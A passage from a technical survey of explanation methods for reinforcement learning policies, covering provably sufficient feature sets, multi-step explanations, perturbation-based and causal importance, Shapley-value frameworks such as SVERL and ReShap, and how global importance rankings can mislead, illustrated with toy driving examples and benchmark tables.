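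If changing one feature alone can change the action, that feature belongs to every sufficient set, so it stays in the explanation whatever order features are removed in. When the light is green and the road is clear, this applies to both the light and the road. When the light is red and the road is blocked, either feature alone is sufficient, so neither belongs to every sufficient set, and a complete explanation would list both alternatives.

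### Explaining a whole run

A policy makes many decisions in an episode, and its earlier decisions affect the states it meets later. Bassan, Amir and colleagues extended the definition to a run of $k$ steps with states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. An explanation is now a list of sets $(E_1, \dots, E_k)$, one for each step. Let $T(x, a, x')$ mean that action $a$ can lead from state $x$ to state $x'$. Consider all sequences of states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ in which each $x_i$ agrees with $s_i$ on the features in $E_i$. The list is sufficient if, for every such sequence,

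$$\text{whenever } T(x_i, \pi(x_i), x_{i+1}) \text{ holds for every } i < k, \quad \pi(x_i) = a_i \text{ for every } i \le k.$$

Any run that follows the environment's rules and matches the original run on the listed features must contain the same $k$ actions.

Suppose the toy network runs for two steps, in the states (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and that the third input never changes during a run. At each step, the third input is sufficient for the network's action. If we explain the steps separately, we list it twice. But once we know it is 1 at the first step, we know it must still be 1 at the second, so the list for the second step can be empty.

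The network still uses the third input at the second step. The set is empty there only because the explanation has already supplied that input's value. Changing the input to 0 at the second step alone, which would break the rules of the environment, would change the action. The same change at the first step wouldn't affect the first action, because inputs 1 and 2 are sufficient there. A reader who took the two sets as a record of which step depends on the third input would therefore pick the wrong step.

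The formula also lets us leave the first set empty and list the third input at the second step, since the rules let us infer either value from the other. A multi-step explanation shows what information fixes the whole run. To find out which inputs affect the action at a particular step, an investigator still has to test that step by itself.

### Four methods on two navigation tasks

Bassan and colleagues compared four ways to find these explanations:

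- **The whole run at once.** This method joins $k$ copies of the network into one large network and explains it as a single decision. The verifier has to handle a network $k$ times the original size.
- **Each step separately.** This method ignores the connections between steps and puts the separate explanations together. The result is sufficient but may not be minimal.
- **Forwards.** This method reduces the set for step 1, then the set for step 2, and so on. It takes the environment's rules into account but needs only one copy of the network per check.
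- **Backwards.** This method finds contrastive sets at individual steps and works back to see whether earlier steps allow the changes they require. It discards impossible changes and computes a minimum set from the rest.

The researchers tested the methods on two tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid to a target, using 8 features: two coordinates each for the agent and the target, and four obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot with 9 features: seven laser distance readings, and the angle and distance to its target. They recorded 100 runs for each task and treated every opening portion of a run as a separate case, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. Each case had a time limit of three hours per step.

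The results below are for finding a minimum explanation. Size is the number of features listed over the whole run, and the averages cover only the cases that a method solved.

| Method | GridWorld: size | GridWorld: time | GridWorld: solved | TurtleBot: size | TurtleBot: time | TurtleBot: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27.1% |
| Each step separately | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
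| Forwards | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% | 6 | 637 s | 28.8% |
| Backwards | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

The clearest comparison is between explaining each step separately and the backwards method, since both solved nearly every GridWorld case. The average case has between five and six steps and more than 40 input values. Separate explanations keep 35 of them, while the backwards method finds 7 that are enough for the whole run.

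The environment's rules explain much of this difference. The target doesn't move, and each move changes one of the agent's coordinates by a known amount, so an explanation that fixes the starting position and the actions so far doesn't need to list the position again. On TurtleBot, a 30-degree turn shifts the laser readings by one sensor, so six of the seven readings carry over from the previous step. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five input values were enough to determine all eight actions, four from the first step and one obstacle sensor reading from the sixth.

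The whole-run method's average of 14 is puzzling. Two methods that both find true minimum sets must agree on the size for any case they both solve, so their averages can differ only because they solved different cases. But the backwards method failed to solve only about three GridWorld cases, and its largest set had 16 features, compared with 32 for the whole-run method. Three cases seem too few to explain the difference in averages, so the solution rates are a safer basis for comparing these methods than the set sizes.

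The order of removal also matters in practice. When the goal was only a minimal explanation, the forwards method solved 99.7 per cent of GridWorld cases in about a second each. These explanations averaged 18 features and were typically more than twice the size of the smallest possible explanation.

### Do faster explanations pass the test?

Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular explainers that give no guarantee. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide an output among the features. For each run, the researchers used each method to select as many features as the backwards method had listed, then checked whether those features were sufficient.

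| Steps in the run | LIME, GridWorld | SHAP, GridWorld | LIME, TurtleBot | SHAP, TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This test is severe because neither method is meant to find sufficient sets, and a selection of the minimum size passes only if it is itself a minimum sufficient set. The results show that the highest-scoring features often don't determine the action, though the scores may still be accurate for what they measure.

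Anchors and SIS provide a fairer comparison because they do aim for sufficient sets. They look for features that are nearly enough to fix a prediction, and test them on samples of other inputs. On three image datasets, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that at most 25 per cent of the feature sets from Anchors and 22 per cent of those from SIS were sufficient. Some sets may have failed because of very rare inputs, since one counterexample is enough to make a set insufficient.

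### Impossible combinations of values

A verifier checks every combination of input values that hasn't been explicitly excluded, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a car's network chooses to wait at a red light wherever the other vehicle is, but would choose to go if both vehicles were in the same cell. Two vehicles can't share a cell, so training never corrects this. The verifier still counts it as a way for the action to change, so the sufficient set includes the other vehicle's location. Many of the extra inputs in the separate explanations for GridWorld appear for a similar reason, because those explanations allow the agent to be at positions it could not have reached.

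The remedy is to add the environment's rules to the check, but this can hide what the policy relies on. Suppose we add the rule that the vehicle ahead moves when the light is green and stands still when it is red. The light's colour can then be inferred from that vehicle's action, so the action alone is a sufficient set, even for a driver who looks only at the light. It is also sufficient for a driver who copies the vehicle ahead, so this explanation no longer distinguishes the two. An investigator has to leave the rule out to detect the copying.

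Any proof also depends on how well the rules describe the real environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that most methods use a simplified model of how the policy and environment interact, and that what the model leaves out affects what the guarantee means. In the TurtleBot test, for example, every step except perhaps the last was a turn on the spot, which made the next laser readings easy to predict. The results don't cover a robot that drives forward through a room for several steps.

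Another way to limit the free features is to let them vary only slightly from their current values, as the image tests in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* do. This gives smaller sets but a weaker guarantee. If a light is coded as 0 for red and 1 for green, a range of 0.1 around the current value never includes the other colour, so the light would look unnecessary in every state.

### Explaining an outcome instead of every action

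An investigator may want to know only why a particular outcome occurred, for example why a car never ran a red light. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) addresses this question for systems with a finite number of states that run forever. It doesn't cover neural networks.

In one example, a controller shares a resource between two users. Once user 1 has made a request, the controller never grants the resource to user 2 again. If both users make requests at every step, user 1's request at the first step is enough to guarantee that user 2 never gets access, so the explanation doesn't have to include any later input.

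Some outcomes of an endless run have no minimal sufficient set. For example, a set that guarantees user 1 receives the resource infinitely often must include infinitely many of user 1's requests. Dropping the earliest request still leaves infinitely many, so the set can always be made smaller. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow the reason to be a pattern, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests", and prove that a single most general pattern always exists. An episode that ends doesn't have this problem, because a finite list of values always contains a minimal sufficient set.

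### Larger networks

The networks that Bassan, Amir and colleagues explained had only two layers of 8 units for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. Checking whether a set is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Finding a minimum set is thought to be even harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, roughly because verifying even a correct guess at the set is hard.

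*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network produces ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so any set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. In the earlier example, holding only the third input at its current value gives the merged network overlapping ranges, 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. After one split, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient alone.

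This cut the average time per explanation, over 100 images, from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. But an explanation that takes hours is useful only for reviewing a decision afterwards, and the networks classified single images rather than controlling anything over time.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use bounds on the network's output to discard features without choosing an order in which to remove them. They also measure how far the resulting set could be from a true minimal one. They report smaller sets and shorter run times than VERIX+, an earlier method, on medium and large networks. Not needing an order makes the search easier, but a decision can still have several minimal explanations.

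### High probability instead of certainty

A strict sufficient set has to include a feature even if that feature changes the action only in one rare combination. Many researchers therefore accept a set that fixes the action with high probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definition. With $z$ a state drawn at random from a distribution $D$, the set $E$ is sufficient at level $\delta$ if

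$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big(\pi(z) = \pi(s) \;\big|\; z \text{ agrees with } s \text{ on } E\big) \ge \delta.$$

If $D$ contains only states that occur under the policy, impossible combinations no longer enlarge the set. However, adding a feature can now lower the probability of the decision. Suppose a car goes only when the light is green and the road is clear, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. The light is green but the road is blocked, so the car waits. With neither feature known, the probability of waiting is 75 per cent. Knowing only that the light is green lowers it to 50 per cent, and also knowing that the road is blocked raises it to 100 per cent.

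As a result, the greedy algorithm can return a set that isn't minimal. With $\delta = 0.7$, if the algorithm frees the road first, the light alone gives only 50 per cent, so it puts the road back. It then frees the light and returns "the road", although the empty set would have passed at 75 per cent. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, whereas an algorithm can find a strict minimal set for a tree quickly.

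The empty set of inputs is a poor explanation because it reflects only what a car usually does. If a car moves forward at 99 steps out of 100, the empty set explains moving at a green light with 99 per cent probability, even if the car would always stop at red. A high-probability explanation can therefore leave out an input that matters in a few critical states.

Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the problem becomes easier if the same set of features is used for all states and only its average probability has to reach $\delta$. When $D$ is a fixed list of recorded states, an algorithm can find a minimal such set in polynomial time, even for a neural network. But that set describes the policy's average behaviour, and the inputs that fix a particular decision remain hard to compute.

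## How much does each input contribute in a given state?

A sufficient set either includes an input or leaves it out. Other explanations give each input an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest way to compute one is to change a single input and measure how much the action changes. Shapley values take more computation because they also account for inputs that act together.

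### Changing one input and watching the action

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* defines the importance of feature $i$ in the current state as

$$w_i = \frac{|A(s_i + \delta) - a|}{\delta}.$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy took, $\delta$ is a small change, and $A(s_i + \delta)$ is the action it would have taken if feature $i$ had been larger by $\delta$. In practice the method averages the scores for an increase and a decrease.

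One of the test cases is a simulated farm where a policy decides each day how much water to give a crop. The policy observes the humidity $H$, the weight of the crop $C$ and the solar radiation $D$, and sets the irrigation to

$$I = \frac{(D^2 - 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2)}{0.6}.$$

On one day $H$ is 0.12, $C$ is 0.44 and $D$ is 0.70, so the irrigation is 0.67. Raising the humidity by 0.1 with the other inputs fixed lowers the irrigation to 0.61, which gives humidity a score of 0.60. The same calculation gives 1.18 for crop weight and 2.11 for radiation. The scores apply only to that day's state, and with a crop weight of 0.9, humidity would score 1.09, because the formula multiplies the humidity term by a term that grows with crop weight.

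The method also follows the effects of a change through the environment. It needs a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which, and it learns the size of each effect from recorded runs. To explain one day, it works out the random influences that must have been present, changes one value, and recomputes everything that depends on it. This lets it score quantities the policy never observes. Rain isn't an input to the irrigation policy, but 70 per cent of any change in rainfall carries over to humidity, so rain scores about 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 through humidity.

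Humidity also affects the crop's weight, and the paper attributes the gap between humidity's score and its smaller direct effect to this second route. But under the simulator's growth equation, this route can change the score by only about 0.03 on the day in question, as long as irrigation stays between 0 and 1. Rain is the better reason to use a causal graph here.

### What a score of zero can mean

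A second test case is a car that has to stop at an obstacle as quickly as possible. Its policy accelerates fully until the remaining distance reaches a critical value, then brakes fully. In the recorded run, the relevance score for the remaining distance was zero at almost every step. The score peaked at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switched from accelerating to braking. The policy uses the distance throughout the run, but a small change in it affects the action only near the switch.

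The score also depends on $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ crosses the switching point from further away, so more steps get a non-zero score, but the peak score is lower because the formula divides by $\delta$. Scores computed with different values of $\delta$ therefore can't be compared directly.

A score of zero can mean that the policy never uses a feature, or only that the change to the feature was too small to alter the action. In simplified blackjack, where a player draws cards to get close to 21 without going over, the total of the player's hand scored zero at most steps. A player who ignored the total would play very badly, but adding one point to it rarely changes the choice between drawing and stopping.

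For such cases the paper offers a second score, which measures the change in expected return instead of the change in the action. This score was non-zero for the hand. But, as in the earlier one-step task, it can be high for a feature that doesn't affect the choice of action. The paper recommends the action-based score by default and the return-based score as a supplement.

### How earlier states affect the present action

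Earlier events can affect a policy's action even when the policy sees only the current state. To measure this, *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* links one copy of the causal graph per time step, changes a value at an earlier step and traces the effect on the current action.

In blackjack, the hand total was about equally important to the final decision no matter which earlier step it was changed at. One extra point early on usually means one extra point at the end. The player's earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the final decision. These results use the return-based score and come from a single game.

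Temporal importance differs from policy reliance. An early card matters because it helped produce the policy's current input state, but if someone changed that card and restored the later hand to its original total, the policy would act as before.

The method also shows that the most important features change during a simulated moon landing. In the run examined, the lander's angle, rate of turn and sideways speed mattered most during roughly the first 70 steps, while it fell freely. Vertical speed became more important over the next 100 steps, as the lander fired its main engine to slow down. At touchdown, horizontal position and horizontal speed scored highest. The paper reports similar results for a saliency method, which changes inputs without following their effects on one another, so the pattern does not depend on the causal graph.

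### Averaging over every order

When the light is red and the road is blocked, either input alone is enough reason to stop, so changing one input at a time misses both. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among cooperating players, avoid this problem. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties form a majority, so each party gets a Shapley value of one third.

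To explain a policy, we treat the features as the players and the policy's output as the payoff. Let $v(C)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. Imagine that we learn the features one at a time, in some order. Each feature changes the expected output when we learn it, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, this is

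$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before feature $i$.

For the traffic rule, let the output be 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait", and suppose that the light and the road each take either value half the time, independently. With nothing known, the expected output is 1/4, because the car goes in one case out of four. Now take a red light and a clear road:

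- If we learn the light first, the expected output falls from 1/4 to 0. Learning about the road then changes nothing.
- If we learn about the road first, the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Learning the light then lowers it to 0.

The light's changes are −1/4 and −1/2, which average to −3/8. The road's changes are 0 and +1/4, which average to +1/8. The other cases work the same way.

| Light | Road | Action | Which single change alters the action? | Shapley value of the light | Shapley value of the road |
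|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Clear | Wait | Light | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Green | Clear | Go | Either | +3/8 | +3/8 |
| Red | Blocked | Wait | Neither | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Green | Blocked | Wait | Road | +1/8 | −3/8 |

A negative value means the feature pushed the output towards waiting. In every row, the two values add up to the actual output minus the starting average of 1/4.

### Why these scores and no others?

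Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get the same score if they always make the same difference.
- **Nullity.** A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If we add two outputs together, the scores add too.

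We can show that only one set of scores is possible by splitting the output into parts, each of which appears once we know a particular group of features. At the red light with a clear road, knowing the light is red adds −1/4 and knowing the road is clear adds +1/4. With the starting 1/4, these parts would give an output of 1/4. The true output is 0, so a further −1/4 must appear only when we know both features.

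Nullity and efficiency assign each single-feature part entirely to its own feature. Symmetry splits the joint part equally between the two features, giving each −1/8. Linearity lets us add the parts, so the light gets −1/4 − 1/8 = −3/8 and the road gets +1/4 − 1/8 = +1/8. The same splitting works for any number of features.

### A non-zero score for an input that isn't needed

At the red light with a clear road, the light is a sufficient set by itself because the road can't change the action once we know the light is red. The road still has a Shapley value of +1/8 because the Shapley value also counts the order in which we learn about the road first. In that order, learning that the road is clear makes going more likely.

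A non-zero Shapley value doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the action. The single-change test is the better way to find out whether the car would have gone on a different road. The Shapley value is more useful when the light is red and the road is blocked, because it divides the credit equally between the two inputs.

Shapley values also depend on how often other states occur, because they compare the decision in one state with the average across all states. Suppose the light is green 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. At the same red light with a clear road, the light's score changes from −0.375 to −0.675 and the road's from +0.125 to +0.225. The rule and the state haven't changed, but a red light is now a bigger departure from the average.

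### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues built a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which they first published in 2023 and extended in 2025. It separates three things that an attribution might explain:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the policy takes a given action.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent can expect. To score features, SVERL hides some of them from the agent in the state under study, lets it act on full information everywhere else, and computes how the expected return changes.
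- **Prediction** is an estimate of the expected return. SVERL hides features from the estimate and leaves the agent's behaviour alone.

Their vehicle that follows road signs illustrates the difference. Each sign gives a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Every turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. A wrong turn at the second junction would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode.

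Explaining the first right turn requires knowing what the vehicle would do if part of the sign were hidden. Beechey and colleagues consider two agents. Agent A follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and turns at random only if it sees neither. For agent A, the direction gets a score of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For agent B, each gets 0.25. Both agents turn right whenever they see the whole sign, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them drive.

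The scores for outcome are different. At the first junction, both features score 0 for both agents because the routes are equally long and the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. At the second junction, turning left gives a return of 9 and turning right gives −1, so a random choice gives 4 on average. Seeing the sign raises the average return by 5. For agent A, all 5 points go to the direction, while for agent B each feature gets 2.5.

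The next table gives all the scores for agent B. Direction and distance have equal scores throughout, so each cell applies to both.

| What the scores explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the turn the vehicle makes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: the expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: the estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because a distance of 10 miles lowers the estimate to 8 from 8.5, the average over the two junctions. The direction gets the same score because, on this route, a sign that points right appears only when the destination is far away.

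Outcome and prediction scores differ even more in noughts and crosses. Two perfect players always draw, so the estimated return is zero in every position and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But when a player must block a line or lose, the opponent's two marks in that line get the highest outcome scores, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the function that estimates an agent's return. According to Beechey and colleagues, the resulting scores explain that estimate, and readers who take them as reasons for the agent's actions risk misunderstanding the agent.

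### Scores that change from step to step

Beechey and colleagues also followed an optimal player through a small game of Mastermind, in which the player has three attempts to guess a hidden two-letter code made of As and Bs. After each guess the player learns how many letters are in the right place, and how many belong in the code but are in the wrong place. The hidden code was AB.

1. The player guesses AA. The empty row at the bottom of the board gets large positive behaviour scores, because it marks the start of the game. All outcome scores are zero, since every first guess is equally good.
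2. One letter was in the right place, so the code is AB or BA, and the player tries BA. The clue about correct positions now has a large positive score for behaviour and outcome. Its prediction score is negative, because a clue of zero would have identified the code as BB.
3. The clues now identify the code, and the player guesses AB. The second guess and its clues get high scores for behaviour, outcome and prediction alike.

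Within three steps, the inputs with the highest behaviour scores change from an empty row to one clue, then to a later guess and its clues. The game is tiny and the policy is optimal, so this result is weak evidence about how large or badly trained networks use their inputs.

### Filling in an unknown input

The policy doesn't define how the road-sign vehicle behaves when part of the sign is hidden. A neural network needs a value for every input, so whoever computes Shapley values has to decide how to handle the hidden ones. One option is to train new policies on fewer features, but these may behave differently from the original. Another is to insert a special value that means "unknown", but there is no reason to expect the network to treat it that way unless its training included such values.

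Without changing the training, there are two common choices. The conditional method averages the policy's output over the states that the policy actually visits and that agree with the known features:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

The marginal method keeps the known features at their current values and takes the unknown ones from states chosen without regard to them:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C}, a)\big].$$

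Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $S$ is a state drawn at random from those the policy visits, and $\bar C$ is the set of features outside $C$. The two methods agree when the features are independent but can give very different scores when they are correlated.

Suppose the light is green half the time and the vehicle ahead always obeys it. A careful car, which follows the light, and the copying car, which follows the vehicle ahead, are both waiting at a red light behind a stationary vehicle. The table gives the scores for the output "go". Its last row gives the causal importance from *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, computed by switching each input to its other value.

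| Method | Careful car: light | Careful car: vehicle ahead | Copying car: light | Copying car: vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Shapley value, marginal | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Causal importance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two cars get identical conditional scores because the state of the light can be inferred from the vehicle ahead, and vice versa. The marginal method distinguishes the cars because it evaluates each policy on combinations that don't occur, such as a red light with the vehicle ahead moving.

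Causal importance also separates them through the score for the vehicle ahead, because moving that vehicle alone affects only the copying car. But the light scores 1 even for the copying car, which doesn't respond to it directly. Turning the light green would make the vehicle ahead move, and the copying car would follow.

The two cars' conditional scores differ if the vehicle ahead sometimes disobeys the light. If it matches the light 90 per cent of the time, the careful car's scores are −0.3 for the light and −0.2 for the vehicle, while the copying car's are −0.2 for the light and −0.3 for the vehicle. The marginal scores stay at −1/2 for the input each car uses and 0 for the other. A reader who saw only the copying car's conditional scores would still conclude that it relied considerably on the light.

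The same thing happens at the road signs. The direction and the distance always change together on the vehicle's usual route, so the conditional method gives each of them 0.25. An agent that reads only the direction therefore gets the same scores as agent B.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. Of all policies that use only the known features, it gives action probabilities with the lowest average squared error from those of the original policy. They also object that the marginal method can evaluate the policy on states that don't exist, where its output may be meaningless. The marginal method's main advantage is that an unused feature always scores zero, but they think this matters little in practice because most neural networks use every input to some degree.

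The objection is strong for combinations that can't occur, such as two vehicles in one cell, but weaker for those that are merely rare. Drivers do sometimes run red lights, for example, and the copying car fails when they do. The marginal method or a direct intervention is better for finding out what a policy relies on, provided the altered states could arise. The conditional method is suited to finding out which observations carry the information behind a decision.

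Conditional scores are therefore poor evidence about causes. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They also report that in their 2023 paper they misread the scores for the taxi's two coordinates, partly because they looked at only some of the combinations that the average covers.

### Learning to estimate the scores

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion sets, and each one requires an average over the states the policy visits. The largest example in the SVERL paper, Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which is near the limit for exact calculation.

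Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in two main stages. In one, a network learns $v(C)$. It is given states with some features hidden and is trained to match the original policy's action probabilities. It can't match them exactly because different states look the same once features are hidden, so it learns the average of those states' probabilities, which is the conditional value.

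A second network learns the Shapley values. It is trained so that, for a randomly chosen set $C$, the scores it gives the features in $C$ add up as nearly as possible to $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$. Training uses some sets more often than others, at frequencies chosen so that the best fit gives the Shapley values. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that all the scores add up to the right total.

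In the traffic rule, when the light is red and the road is clear, the targets are −1/4 for the light alone and +1/4 for the road alone. These add up to 0, but the total has to be −1/4. Splitting the difference equally subtracts 1/8 from each, which gives −3/8 and +1/8, the same values as before.

For outcomes, another network must learn the expected return for every combination of state and hidden features. Beechey and Şimşek tested each stage on a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, a typical error of less than 0.1. Errors carried over between stages, so the final scores were less accurate when the earlier stages were also estimated.

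They then trained the behaviour networks on larger versions of the game:

| Version | Features | States | Updates to learn $v(C)$ | Updates to learn the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guesses | 24 | at least 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| Five guesses | 30 | at least 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| Six guesses | 36 | at least 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

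The amount of training hardly changed as the game grew. However, nobody can compute exact scores for games of this size, so the results show that training settles down but not that the scores are right. A low training error in the second network means only that its outputs are close to the first network's, which may be wrong.

In one example from the largest version, the scores look sensible. The second, third and fourth guesses had narrowed the code down to some arrangement of one B and three Cs, and the rows for those guesses got the highest scores for the agent's next guess. The first guess, now redundant, and the unused rows had little influence.

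Beechey and Şimşek also developed a version without the first network. Whenever training the second network requires a value of $v(C)$, this version draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. A single draw is a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out during training. On the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. It requires matching states, which are hard to find when features are continuous or most combinations are rare.

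Explanations also have to stay accurate while the policy is still learning. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per agent update, their errors rose sharply as the agent's play improved, but with ten or more, the errors stayed fairly low.

### From scores to a simpler policy

An agent that plays from images has no ready-made list of meaningful features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends Shapley explanations to such agents. For two Atari video games, a neural network compresses four successive screen images into 16 numbers, and SHAP gives each number a score for each decision. The researchers also fit a simple model to predict the agent's action from the same 16 numbers. They collect the training data by running each agent for 1,000 episodes.

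The Shapley values describe which inputs influence the original agent. The simple model is a separate approximation that a person can trace, and it learns from the agent's states and actions rather than from those values. In one state of the game Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a decision tree checks the 13th, 7th and 11th of 16 numbers and then picks action 7. The numbers have no stated meaning, so a reader can follow the steps but can't tell whether the agent responded to a ghost, a wall or a pellet.

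Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of simple model on agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. The table gives each model's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
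| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as a scale. If actions 6 and 8 are about equally likely, it may predict action 7, which could be a quite different action.

Agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, took the same action at every step in both Atari games. Their Shapley values were negligible, as they should be for a policy that ignores its inputs, and every simple model reproduced the agents' actions perfectly. These results don't measure how well the method explains an agent whose actions depend on its inputs.

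The eight features in the Lunar Lander task have physical meanings, so its explanations are easier to interpret. In one state the tree checks the vertical speed, then the rate of turn, then the vertical speed again, and fires the main engine. But matching the agent's actions didn't guarantee a similar return. For the DQN agent, the tree chose the same action in 78 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73 per cent, yet the tree earned less than half the agent's return and logistic regression nearly twice as much. A wrong action lowers the return far more in some states than in others, but the percentage of matching actions weights every state equally.

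## What does one importance ranking for the whole policy hide?

Nobody can read a separate explanation for each of thousands of decisions, so researchers often give each feature one score for the whole policy and rank the features by score. Each score is an average over states. If the traffic light determines one of a driving policy's actions and the vehicle ahead determines another, the top-ranked feature may have no effect on the decision a reader cares about.

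### Computing a global score

Permutation importance measures how often a policy changes its action when its information about one feature is wrong. An investigator records $N$ states from the policy's runs, shuffles the values of feature $i$ among them, leaves every other feature alone, and queries the policy again. If $\tilde s_k$ is the state $s_k$ with its new value of feature $i$, the score is

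$$P_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(\tilde s_k) \neq \pi(s_k)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't. Model reliance uses the same idea, but with prediction errors instead of changed actions.

Another common score starts from attributions for single decisions, such as Shapley values, and averages their sizes:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |\phi_i(s_k)|.$$

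Without the absolute values, a feature's Shapley values could average to zero if it pushes the action one way in some states and the opposite way in others. In the go/wait rule, for example, the light's four Shapley values add up to zero.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, rank features by an average of this kind. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and score each feature by how strongly a small change in it alters the prediction, averaged over states. When the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the pole's angle comes first. When the task is to land a spacecraft on the moon, horizontal position comes first, followed by vertical speed.

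These rankings agree with the physics, but they describe the learned model of the environment, not the policy. A policy that ignored the pole's angle would get much the same ranking, because the angle would still affect where the pole goes next. The single list for the moon landing also doesn't show when each feature matters, and the most important features can change between free fall and touchdown, as in the landing described earlier.

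da Costa Cunha and colleagues also report that their scores vary 82 per cent less between nearby states than random scores do. Random scores are a low bar, and steadiness isn't evidence of accuracy. A list that never changed would vary least of all, but at a traffic light the relevant features should change when the colour does.

### A ranking that is wrong at the red light

Suppose an investigator records 100 decisions by a car and scrambles one feature at a time. The last row of the table gives the global scores.

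| Situation | Decisions | Scrambling the light changes the action | Scrambling the vehicle changes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a red light, road clear | 4 | Half the time | Never |
| Behind the other vehicle, away from the light | 40 | Never | Half the time |
| Everything else | 56 | Never | Never |
| All decisions | 100 | 2% | 20% |

The light feature changes 4 × ½ = 2 decisions and the vehicle feature changes 40 × ½ = 20, so the vehicle appears ten times as important. At the red light, however, the light feature changes half the decisions and the vehicle feature changes none. An engineer who simplified the policy by dropping every feature that scored below 5 per cent would remove the only feature that stops the car from running red lights.

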